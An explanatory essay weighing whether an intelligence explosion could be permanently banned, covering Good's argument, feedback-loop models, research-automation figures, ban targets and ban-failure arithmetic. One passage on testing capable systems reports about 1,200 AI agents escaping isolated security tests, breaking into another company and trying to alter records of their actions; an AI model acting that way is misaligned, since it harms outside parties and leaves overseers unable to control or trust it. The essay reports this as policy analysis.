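# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Can Be Permanently Prevented, and How to Compare Its Risk with That of Other Technologies

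## The question and the two judgements it calls for

An intelligence explosion, or take-off, is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI systems faster and faster, until they far surpass human ability. Some researchers fear it because people might permanently lose control of the resulting systems. Others hope it would cure diseases and end poverty. Researchers also disagree about whether one can happen.

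The possibility of an intelligence explosion calls for two practical judgements. The first is whether people could permanently stop every government, company and individual from starting one. The second is how to judge the safety of advanced AI if they could not. No world free of risk would then be available, so the comparison has to be with what would otherwise happen: a ban that fails, another dangerous technology that arrives before AI, a later attempt at the same thing, or a more careless rival.

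### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. If people were able to design this machine, it could design something better than itself, and each successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

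The argument shows only what such machines *could* do. An explosion also requires each machine in turn to do what it can. Someone has to set it to work, or it has to start on its own. Chips and electricity have to be available, and the machines have to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. The process might stall by itself at any of these points, and people who wanted to stop it would have to act at one of them.

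A variant of the argument considers speed alone. Suppose engineers double the speed of computer chips every two years, and AI systems exactly as good as those engineers, running on those chips, take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years, however many doublings it includes. No real process would follow this series for long, since factories and physical tests do not speed up along with the AI systems' thinking. Still, the calculation shows how a feedback loop differs from ordinary technical progress, in which researchers continue to think at about the same speed.

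Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applied the argument to a present-day AI company in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In her account, the company trains a model that is better than its best researchers at improving AI, and then has a strong commercial incentive to hand the research over to it. The model does not need sleep, and the company can run many copies at once because, by her figures, training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it. What one copy learns might pass to all the others.

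She also reported a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers that used a definition one could, in principle, check against events. Under this definition, AI automates most research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely. Their answers are informed opinions about something no one has experienced, and are best read as a reason to take the possibility seriously.

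One serious objection is that AI systems may be able to improve only as fast as people can build data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that better methods can raise performance on existing hardware. Another objection is that no single mind has ever made something cleverer than itself, and that such progress takes a whole civilisation. She answers with the example of the board game Go. People refined it over many generations, and a DeepMind program reached a superhuman level after days of practice against itself. This example is weaker than it looks, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is immediately clear whether a program has improved. Much of AI research offers no such signal. Paul Christiano, whom she describes as the head of the US government's AI Safety Institute, thought a runaway process was possible but that AI would more likely become gradually more useful to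 AI research. Gradual change would leave people time to intervene.

### Superintelligence, existential risk and compute

An intelligence explosion is a process that would produce superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than people in nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. Developers might also reach superintelligence slowly, with people doing most of the research, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the result could be dangerous either way. An explosion would add to the danger because its speed might make safeguards obsolete before anyone had tested them, whereas engineers could adapt them over years of gradual progress.

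The danger in question is existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disaster that left everyone alive but permanently powerless would also count. Bostrom also listed, in order of probability, eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end. Badly programmed superintelligence ranked fourth, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early book-length study of how to build an AI that reliably acts for people's benefit.

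Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), that goes into training an AI system. A bill that reached the US House of Representatives in September 2026 would class a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, or ten million billion billion, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which could compete with OpenAI's best reasoning models of the time at an alleged training cost of under $6 million. Anyone who hopes to limit AI by limiting chips has to account for both compute and algorithmic progress, because a developer who cannot get more compute may still find a better method.

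### Prevention, delay and control

People who say they want to stop an intelligence explosion may have any of three aims in mind. Permanent prevention means that no one ever starts one. Delay means that it happens later than it otherwise would. The most common form of delay is a pause, which is meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met. Control means that the systems an explosion produces, whenever it happens, do what people intend.

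Permanent prevention is by far the most demanding of these. Yudkowsky argued that opponents of human cloning succeed if cloning stays rare, expensive and secret, because a few clones would hardly alter society. He contrasted this with AI, which he called a *catalytic* technology, meaning that a ban fails if anyone develops it even once. Relinquishment, a decision not to develop a technology at all, therefore prevents AI only if every possible developer makes that decision and keeps to it. If one country relinquishes AI and others do not, it can at most delay the technology.

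Evidence that a measure delays an intelligence explosion can easily be mistaken for evidence that it prevents one. Suppose, for illustration, that governments cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations, that a system able to start an explosion would take eight times as many with today's methods, and that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every year. After three years the requirement has fallen to 10²⁵, and a developer can build the system without breaking the rule. Inspectors who had recorded perfect compliance over those three years would have good evidence that the cap delays an explosion but none that it prevents one, and the cap could fail in the fourth year. Governments might lower the cap each year to keep pace, but they would have to continue for as long as methods improved, and each cut would bring more ordinary computing under the rule.

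Success at control also does nothing to prevent an intelligence explosion. OpenAI has described a policy of raising the limits on AI capability gradually as safety methods improve. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts this policy with proposals for a permanent prohibition. Even if the policy worked and every new OpenAI model obeyed every order to shut down, another developer with similar chips and no interest in safety would be as free to start an explosion as before.

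People disagree about whether delay helps with control. Yudkowsky argued that growing computing power lowers the skill needed to build an AI, but not the skill needed to work out how to make one safe. If he was right, ten years of delay in which chips kept improving would end with more people able to build a dangerous system and a safety problem as hard as ever. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the opposite view. By her figures, only 1 to 3% of AI research goes into safety, and the people who do it need time that regulation could give them. Whether delay helps depends on what happens during it, so its length alone is a poor guide to how much it improves control. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against a pause that stops the well-known companies and leaves the chip industry alone. It is much weaker against a pause that also holds back hardware, or one in which many more people take up safety research.

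These aims are easily confused, even in careful writing. Hastings-Woodhouse answers the question of whether people can prevent an intelligence explosion by saying that it is not inevitable, and she points to a pause on the most powerful systems, compulsory safety tests, and research into controlling AI that is smarter than people. The pause would delay an explosion, while the tests and research are mainly means of control. All of them may be worth having, but none would stop everyone permanently. One can check whether a proposal would do so by looking for a date or condition at which it ends and for developers it does not bind.

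### Why the two judgements belong together

If permanent prevention is possible, people who learn that advanced AI is unsafe can refuse to build it. Refusal may have drawbacks, but a world without superintelligence is one of the options. If permanent prevention is impossible, somebody will run the risk sooner or later, even if one country or one generation refuses. People can still influence who runs it, when, with what precautions, and after which other technologies have arrived, so the only remaining question is which of the available futures is the least dangerous.

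The same AI project can therefore be the right or wrong choice, depending on the alternatives. Take a project with a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. If a ban would hold permanently and carry little risk of its own, the ban is far safer. But if no ban would hold, and a rival project with a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would otherwise finish first, going ahead is less dangerous. People may agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree about whether to go ahead only because they disagree about whether anyone could stop it.

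Good's paper already contains such a comparison. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Nobody who believed that could regard a permanent ban as the cautious option. Yudkowsky connected the two judgements explicitly in 2001. The year before, the computer scientist Bill Joy had published an article calling for the relinquishment of several dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky thought this was unachievable for AI, and held that people who try to halt change altogether lose the chance to "choose between changes". He opened his analysis with a passage from Machiavelli's *The Prince* that describes prudence as choosing the less bad course. He then weighed the risk of going ahead against the risk of a ban that would probably fail.

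His conclusion depends on his premise that relinquishment is close to impossible, so a reader who doubts the premise need not accept the conclusion. There are also many possibilities between a ban that is certain to last for ever and one that is certain to fail. A ban might last ten years or two hundred, and nobody could know in advance which. The judgement about prevention is then a probability, and the risks cannot be compared without it.

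The question became practical again in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders has said he will revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar.

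Judging whether such a prohibition could succeed, and what to do if it could not, takes several steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The first is to define exactly what people would have to prevent, since a ban needs a definite target. The second is to estimate how long a ban could last and check that estimate against the history of other technologies that societies have tried to hold back. The third is to assess by the same standard what the bans now proposed could achieve, and to consider what people would have to give up to make any of them permanent. The last is to compare the risk of going ahead with the risk of a failed ban, the dangers of other technologies, the risk of making the same attempt later, and what less careful rivals would do.

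## Deciding what would have to be prevented

A ban on an intelligence explosion needs a target that an inspector could recognise. The explosion itself is a poor target because it would consist of ordinary activities such as writing code and running experiments. Lawmakers could instead forbid the resulting system, the automated research that produces it, or the chips and training runs behind that research. Which of these makes sense depends on how the process would work and how far it has already gone.

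### How the feedback loop works

To do research on AI, a system has to choose an idea, write the code, run an experiment and judge from the result what to try next. If it can do everything except choose ideas, people have to supply them, and the research goes only as fast as they do. A successful experiment might yield a training method that reaches the same capability with half the compute. The company can then use that method to train a better system, which replaces the old one and does more research on the same chips.

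*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

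Improvements tend to get harder to find, which slows this growth. In a simple model, the balance between the two depends on r, the number of times AI capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Capability here means the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do, and cumulative research effort means all the research done so far. If cumulative effort is E, capability grows in proportion to E^r.

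Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their capability doubles the research effort they supply each month. Each doubling of capability requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the systems supply effort twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the effort and twice the time. If r is 1, it takes twice the effort and the same time. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes twelve.

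| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 1.9 | 12 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Progress continues when r is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last, whereas each takes less time when r is above 1. At an r of 1.9, the first five doublings take about 35 months, and all the later ones, however many, would take about eight more months in total. The chip-speed series described earlier, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the extreme case in which improvements never get harder to find and r is infinite. In practice r would fall as methods approached physical limits, so any acceleration would eventually stop, but the danger is that AI could far exceed human ability before then.

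### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r directly, because no company has fully automated its research. Researchers infer r from history by comparing how fast AI methods improved with how fast the effort behind them grew. If the efficiency of methods and the research effort both triple in a year, r is 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made such estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculated that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

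That calculation assumes the central estimates are correct. Ho and Whitfill stressed that their ranges include values above and below 1, and that their measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect. The estimates are also based on the work of human researchers, and nobody knows whether a large automated workforce would get the same returns. Many copies of one system might duplicate each other's work, for example. The estimates make an accelerating loop plausible, but they are too uncertain to show whether r is above 1.

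Much of the recent work on this question comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued there in 2025 that automating AI research could set off an explosion through better software alone. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Davidson and Houlden call these figures guesses, but the gap between them is useful because three years of progress in one would be a serious shock to governments without necessarily producing anything far beyond human ability.

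### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also improve AI through hardware. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip production loop, they and the machines they direct make more chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note its authors describe as rough, examines whether each loop would speed up over time.

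The loops run at very different speeds. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip usually takes years of construction and manufacturing. This is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. For someone designing a ban, the difference in visibility matters at least as much. Chip factories are large, expensive and few, while the software loop needs no new buildings and could run in existing data centres.

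*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial feedback loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. The economists who wrote the paper, led by Tom Cunningham of the testing organisation METR, consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside AI companies. It also happens with most successful products, so a ban on every feedback loop would forbid ordinary business.

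### The case that there is nothing to prevent

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumption that progress will keep accelerating over many doublings. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gives reasons to expect the opposite: ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physics sets limits.

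Chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But r was still about 5, well above 1, because density doubled about twenty times over roughly four decades while research effort doubled about four times. Progress in chips did not explode, because the number of human researchers does not double whenever chip density does. Thorstad's point about many doublings in a row is harder to answer, since r has to stay above 1 throughout and nobody has data on AI systems far more capable than today's.

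The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would suddenly accelerate, but a weaker reason to doubt the loop, which only requires AI companies to adopt their own products, as they do quickly.

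The two positions are compatible if AI improves unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. If only narrow capabilities accelerated, AI might become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics while progress elsewhere stayed slow. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, but they also describe how a narrow acceleration might spread, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn new skills from very few examples.

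Limits on compute may be a more serious obstacle. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and OpenAI is estimated to have used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments predict what will work at large scale, the obstacle mostly disappears. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

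A related problem is that some improvements help only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and about 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability eventually stops rising unless training compute rises too, however good the algorithms become. They also offer a less restrictive explanation. Companies have been adding compute every year, so they may have looked only for methods that suit large models, and might find others if their compute stopped growing.

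Even a real acceleration could be short. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Even if they cut that process's compute to zero, the run would still need half its original compute, so the total gain could never exceed a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call such short accelerations growth spurts. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues more broadly that the self-improvement loop will lose efficiency at every step. It predicts that more agents and more compute will bring more repetition, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential.

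Supporters of the explosion hypothesis have replies to several of these points. Developers can improve a model repeatedly after its main training run, which avoids some of the wait for new runs, which take three months or more. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from which of their own attempts succeed, so they depend less on text written by people. Davidson and colleagues showed in a 2026 paper that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome the delays caused by tasks that remain hard to automate. However, nobody has measured which tasks those are or how much they would slow the rest.

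The sceptics have therefore shown that an intelligence explosion is uncertain and might end early, but not that it is too unlikely to plan for. If they are right, a permanent ban would still have drawbacks but would prevent nothing. Any later comparison of risks should include that possibility.

### Where the loop stood in late 2026

AI systems now do a large part of the work at the companies that build them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

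These figures measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, people would still have to do the other 74%, so the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. This fits with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety and performance report published with the model), in which Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

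*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes observers who interpret the same facts differently. Some see the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They took r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They estimated that raising the score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop can sustain an acceleration only if each point gained makes research at least 15% more productive.

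To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The authors think the engineers probably overestimated, so the true gain may be lower. In a separate survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point.

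The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of algorithmic progress that is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that estimate is right and research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would already exceed it. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result is reasonable evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration was under way by mid-2026, but we can infer little from it about 2028.

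Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains had not reached the threshold, and expect the gap to keep closing. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Respondents to a METR survey in August 2025 were more cautious. Their median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records. The survey predates most of the automation described above.

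### Choosing a target

**The finished system.** A ban on superintelligence itself would interfere least with other work. Companies could still sell ordinary AI products, and scientists could still do research. But inspectors can test a system only after someone has trained it, and a rule that applied at release would come too late because companies use new models internally first. In the table's fastest case, an inspector who recognised the danger after the fifth doubling would have about eight months before the projection reaches infinity.

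Capable systems may also be difficult to test. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation, but coordinated with each other, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. A law would also have to define superintelligence, even though a system might far surpass people in mathematics and computer security while remaining mediocre at other work.

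**The automated research loop.** Signs of this target appear earlier, and some are already visible. A company can measure how much research its AI systems lead, how much compute they use for it, and how fast its algorithms improve. In its summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI, the policy institute where Chan works, lists measures that would use such data, including auditors based inside the companies, compulsory reporting, a speed limit on capability growth, and an option to shut down high-stakes experiments. These measures would steer or slow the loop, and a permanent ban would need similar data.

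It is hard to decide how much use of AI in AI research to prohibit. A rule that AI may lead at most 20% of a company's research would have allowed Anthropic's work in March 2026 and forbidden it in August. Anthropic could comply with this rule by having an employee approve each step without really examining it. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would be easier to enforce, but it would stop programmers from using coding assistants and safety researchers from using AI to find faults in AI.

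A ban on the loop would also leave developers able to run it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *automatability*, the point at which AI can do the research as well and as cheaply as people, from automation, companies' actual use of AI to do it. Governments could forbid automation while models became more capable of it. A developer who later broke the ban could start at full speed, so the ban would become more fragile the longer it lasted.

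One target is the inputs to AI training, mainly chips and large data centres. Chips are physical goods from a small number of factories, and large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Inspectors could find both before anyone trained a dangerous system, which makes inputs the earliest of the targets. Blocking them is also possible in practice. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The drawback is that medicine, weather forecasting and ordinary business use the same chips.

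Training runs are a narrower input, and a developer can calculate the size of a run in advance. A limit on individual runs would leave most uses of chips alone, but it would also miss most AI research. If experiments take about 90% of research compute, a developer could obey the limit and still run thousands of smaller experiments that improve its algorithms, which would weaken the limit. Restricting research ideas themselves would close this gap, but it would require policing much of computer science. Inspectors would also have little to look for, since a new algorithm may begin as a few lines on a whiteboard.

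How well limits on inputs would work depends on whether progress requires ever larger experiments, which is unresolved. If it does, a freeze on chips would stop the software loop, but the loop would also be less likely to lead to an explosion without a freeze. If small experiments are enough, an explosion is more likely, and the chips already installed might suffice for it. Because limits on chips are most effective where the danger is smallest, a serious attempt at permanent prevention would probably have to cover automated research as well.

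A proposed ban is flawed if inspectors can check its central definition only after the forbidden system exists. Definitions that lawmakers borrow from research can have this flaw. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time, which is convenient in mathematics but impossible for an inspector to observe. Chan and colleagues define it as years of progress compressed into months or less, which people could confirm only after those months had passed. Even *recursive self-improvement*, the usual technical term for the loop, has no agreed meaning, and two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that this has caused much confusion.

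Lawmakers can test a draft law by asking what measurement, taken today at a named company, would show a violation. No such measurement exists yet for a ban on superintelligence. One does exist for a limit on the share of research that AI leads, but the companies hold the data. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI inside these companies or do not specify which indicators the companies must report.

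## Estimating how long a ban could last

Even if governments agreed on a target that inspectors could measure and every major country banned it, the ban would have to outlast every later election, war and technical advance to prevent an intelligence explosion permanently. Several influential writers have argued that no ban could last that long. Their argument is stronger against some bans than others, and numerical estimates make it easier to assess.

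### The argument that prevention cannot last

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made an early forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and that no one would then be able to control progress. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

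Vinge took seriously the possibility that an intelligence explosion would never happen. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the computers of the time might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge thought that, in that case, engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and the growth of computing power would level off in the early 2000s.

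Vernor Vinge thought that if an intelligence explosion could happen, it would, even if every government in the world was terrified of it. He argued that automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This explains why a country gains little by being the only one to ban AI. It is less convincing about the case Vinge raised, in which all governments are afraid. For a ban to fail then, someone would have to build the system out of every government's reach, or a government would have to cheat to gain an advantage that it expected to survive. Vinge also identified another weakness of bans, which is that AI research is only one route to superhuman intelligence. A ban on it would leave open the others he listed, which are computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological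 improvement of the human mind. People who became more intelligent by one of these routes might find the forbidden AI easier to build.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had similar fears but drew the opposite conclusion. In Wired (2000), he called for relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His concern was genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), all of which might produce things that copy themselves. He rejected defensive shields against these technologies because he expected the shields' side effects to be at least as dangerous.

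Joy thought relinquishment depended on people agreeing "as a species" about what they wanted. He thought the world of 1945 had been simpler, because governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories and detect nuclear tests by their radioactivity. Companies would develop the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would need access to private businesses on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need the courage to report their colleagues. He expected verification to be difficult but not impossible, and proposed that the difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. By this standard, a ban on AI would be hard to verify, because the same chips and much of the same code serve both. Joy also conceded that ideas, unlike uranium, do not have to be mined and can spread by copying.

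In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Yudkowsky objected to the word "we" in Joy's essay. He argued that a humanity united enough to decide against AI could far more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. At most, he could imagine the United States and most other countries adopting a policy against AI while computing power continued to grow.

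He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that sinks as computers improve, and the best existing AI projects as peaks below it. Someone builds an AI when the line touches the highest peak. A ban might remove the tallest peaks, but the line would keep sinking until it reached countries that ignored the ban, then smaller factions, and then a lone hacker. Eventually computers would be so powerful that an AI might arise by accident.

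Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who hoped to stop the progress of chips as well should first persuade the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, as a test case, since they have few or no civilian uses. The comparison is fair about civilian uses, since AI has so many. But the test is too hard in another respect, because nuclear powers would have to surrender weapons they already own and rely on, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require them to forgo something nobody has yet.

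He also estimated how long a ban would delay a technology, writing that relinquishing it makes sense only if having it "a few years later" is worth letting a state or group that ignores the ban develop it first. Few people would accept that trade for a three-year delay, but many might for a hundred-year delay, so the length matters a great deal even if every ban eventually fails.

### The technological completion conjecture

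Nick Bostrom extended the argument to technology in general. His *technological completion conjecture* is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. *Differential Technology Development*, by Anders Sandberg, quotes the conjecture from a 2009 paper. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, Bostrom repeated the idea in 2014 in his book *Superintelligence* and in a talk.

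In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) said that all generally useful technologies will be developed "unless civilization collapses". This condition does not allow for a flourishing civilisation that deliberately stops research. The 2009 version does, because people can choose to cease their efforts. Both versions rule out permanently stopping AI development while medicine and physics continue to advance, which is what most supporters of a ban want.

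Bostrom used the conjecture to argue that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence and other powerful technologies sooner or later, and can choose only the order in which they face them. That follows if the conjecture is certain, but if it is only probable, there is some chance that people will never face at least one of these dangers.

The evidence for the conjecture consists mainly of old ideas that someone eventually carried out. Sandberg mentions Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine with a rotating screw, which became the helicopter a few centuries later, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator of the 1820s, most of which had been built by 1991. These examples show that a long delay need not be permanent. But a list of ideas that were carried out cannot show how many were not, and nobody was trying to stop Babbage's machine.

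Sandberg points out that the conjecture cannot be literally true. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while a civilisation has finite time and resources, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He considers this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether a civilisation can obtain a capability when someone, perhaps an individual or a small group, wants it. He still thinks the danger of world-ending technologies is a good reason for people to try to make the conjecture false by acting together.

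It also sets no date. Paper lanterns that flew on hot air were apparently in use before AD 200, but nobody flew in a hot-air balloon until 1783. In an earlier essay, *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) asked people who doubt that a technology will arrive whether they mean never or just not soon, and invited them to consider fifty, two hundred and ten thousand years. People who think a ban would work can ask themselves the same question.

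### Turning the argument into a yearly failure rate

The yearly failure rate, *h*, is the chance that a ban still in force breaks down in a given year. Repeal and a successful secret project both count as breakdowns, because either would make an intelligence explosion possible. If *h* stays constant, a ban survives *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*.

If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual chance of failure would have to be about 0.01%. At any constant failure rate above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time. The classic argument relies on this arithmetic, which doesn't assume that the ban is badly designed.

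The failure rate also depends on how many actors could break the ban. Suppose twenty countries or companies each have a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, and their decisions are independent. The chance that none of them does is 0.995²⁰, or 90.5%, so the ban has about a 9.5% chance of failing each year and only a 37% chance of lasting a decade, even though each actor is very reliable. With two hundred such actors, the yearly failure rate would be 63%. In Yudkowsky's sequence from countries to factions to individuals, the number of actors who could break the ban grows at each step.

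The actors would probably not be independent. If all twenty depended on the same chip suppliers, one effective control could stop them all, and if it failed, several might break the ban together. Clustering like this leaves more years without a violation. If each actor still had a 0.5% chance of breaking the ban each year, the chance that at least one did could be between 0.5%, if they always broke it in the same years, and 10%, the sum of the separate risks, if no two ever did.

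It helps to split *h* by cause. For example, a ban might have a 0.4% yearly chance that a major power withdraws, 0.3% that a secret project succeeds, 0.2% that governments repeal it and 0.1% that researchers cross the line by accident. These invented figures add up to 1%. Perfect inspection might eliminate every risk except repeal, which would raise the chance of lasting a century from 37% to 82%. But the remaining political risk would still limit the chance of lasting a millennium to about 14%.

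### When the failure rate changes

All these calculations assume that a ban is as likely to fail in its three-hundredth year as in its first. The classic argument depends on this strong assumption or a worse one. If *h* instead starts at 1% a year and falls smoothly, halving every decade, the risk over all future time adds up to 0.01 × 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.144, and the chance that the ban lasts forever is e^(−0.144), or about 87%.

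The table compares this case with some others. All begin near 1% a year.

| Yearly failure rate | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Halves every decade | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Halves every decade, plus a constant 0.05% | 93% | 85% | 82% | 52% |
| Doubles every decade | 87% | 1% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

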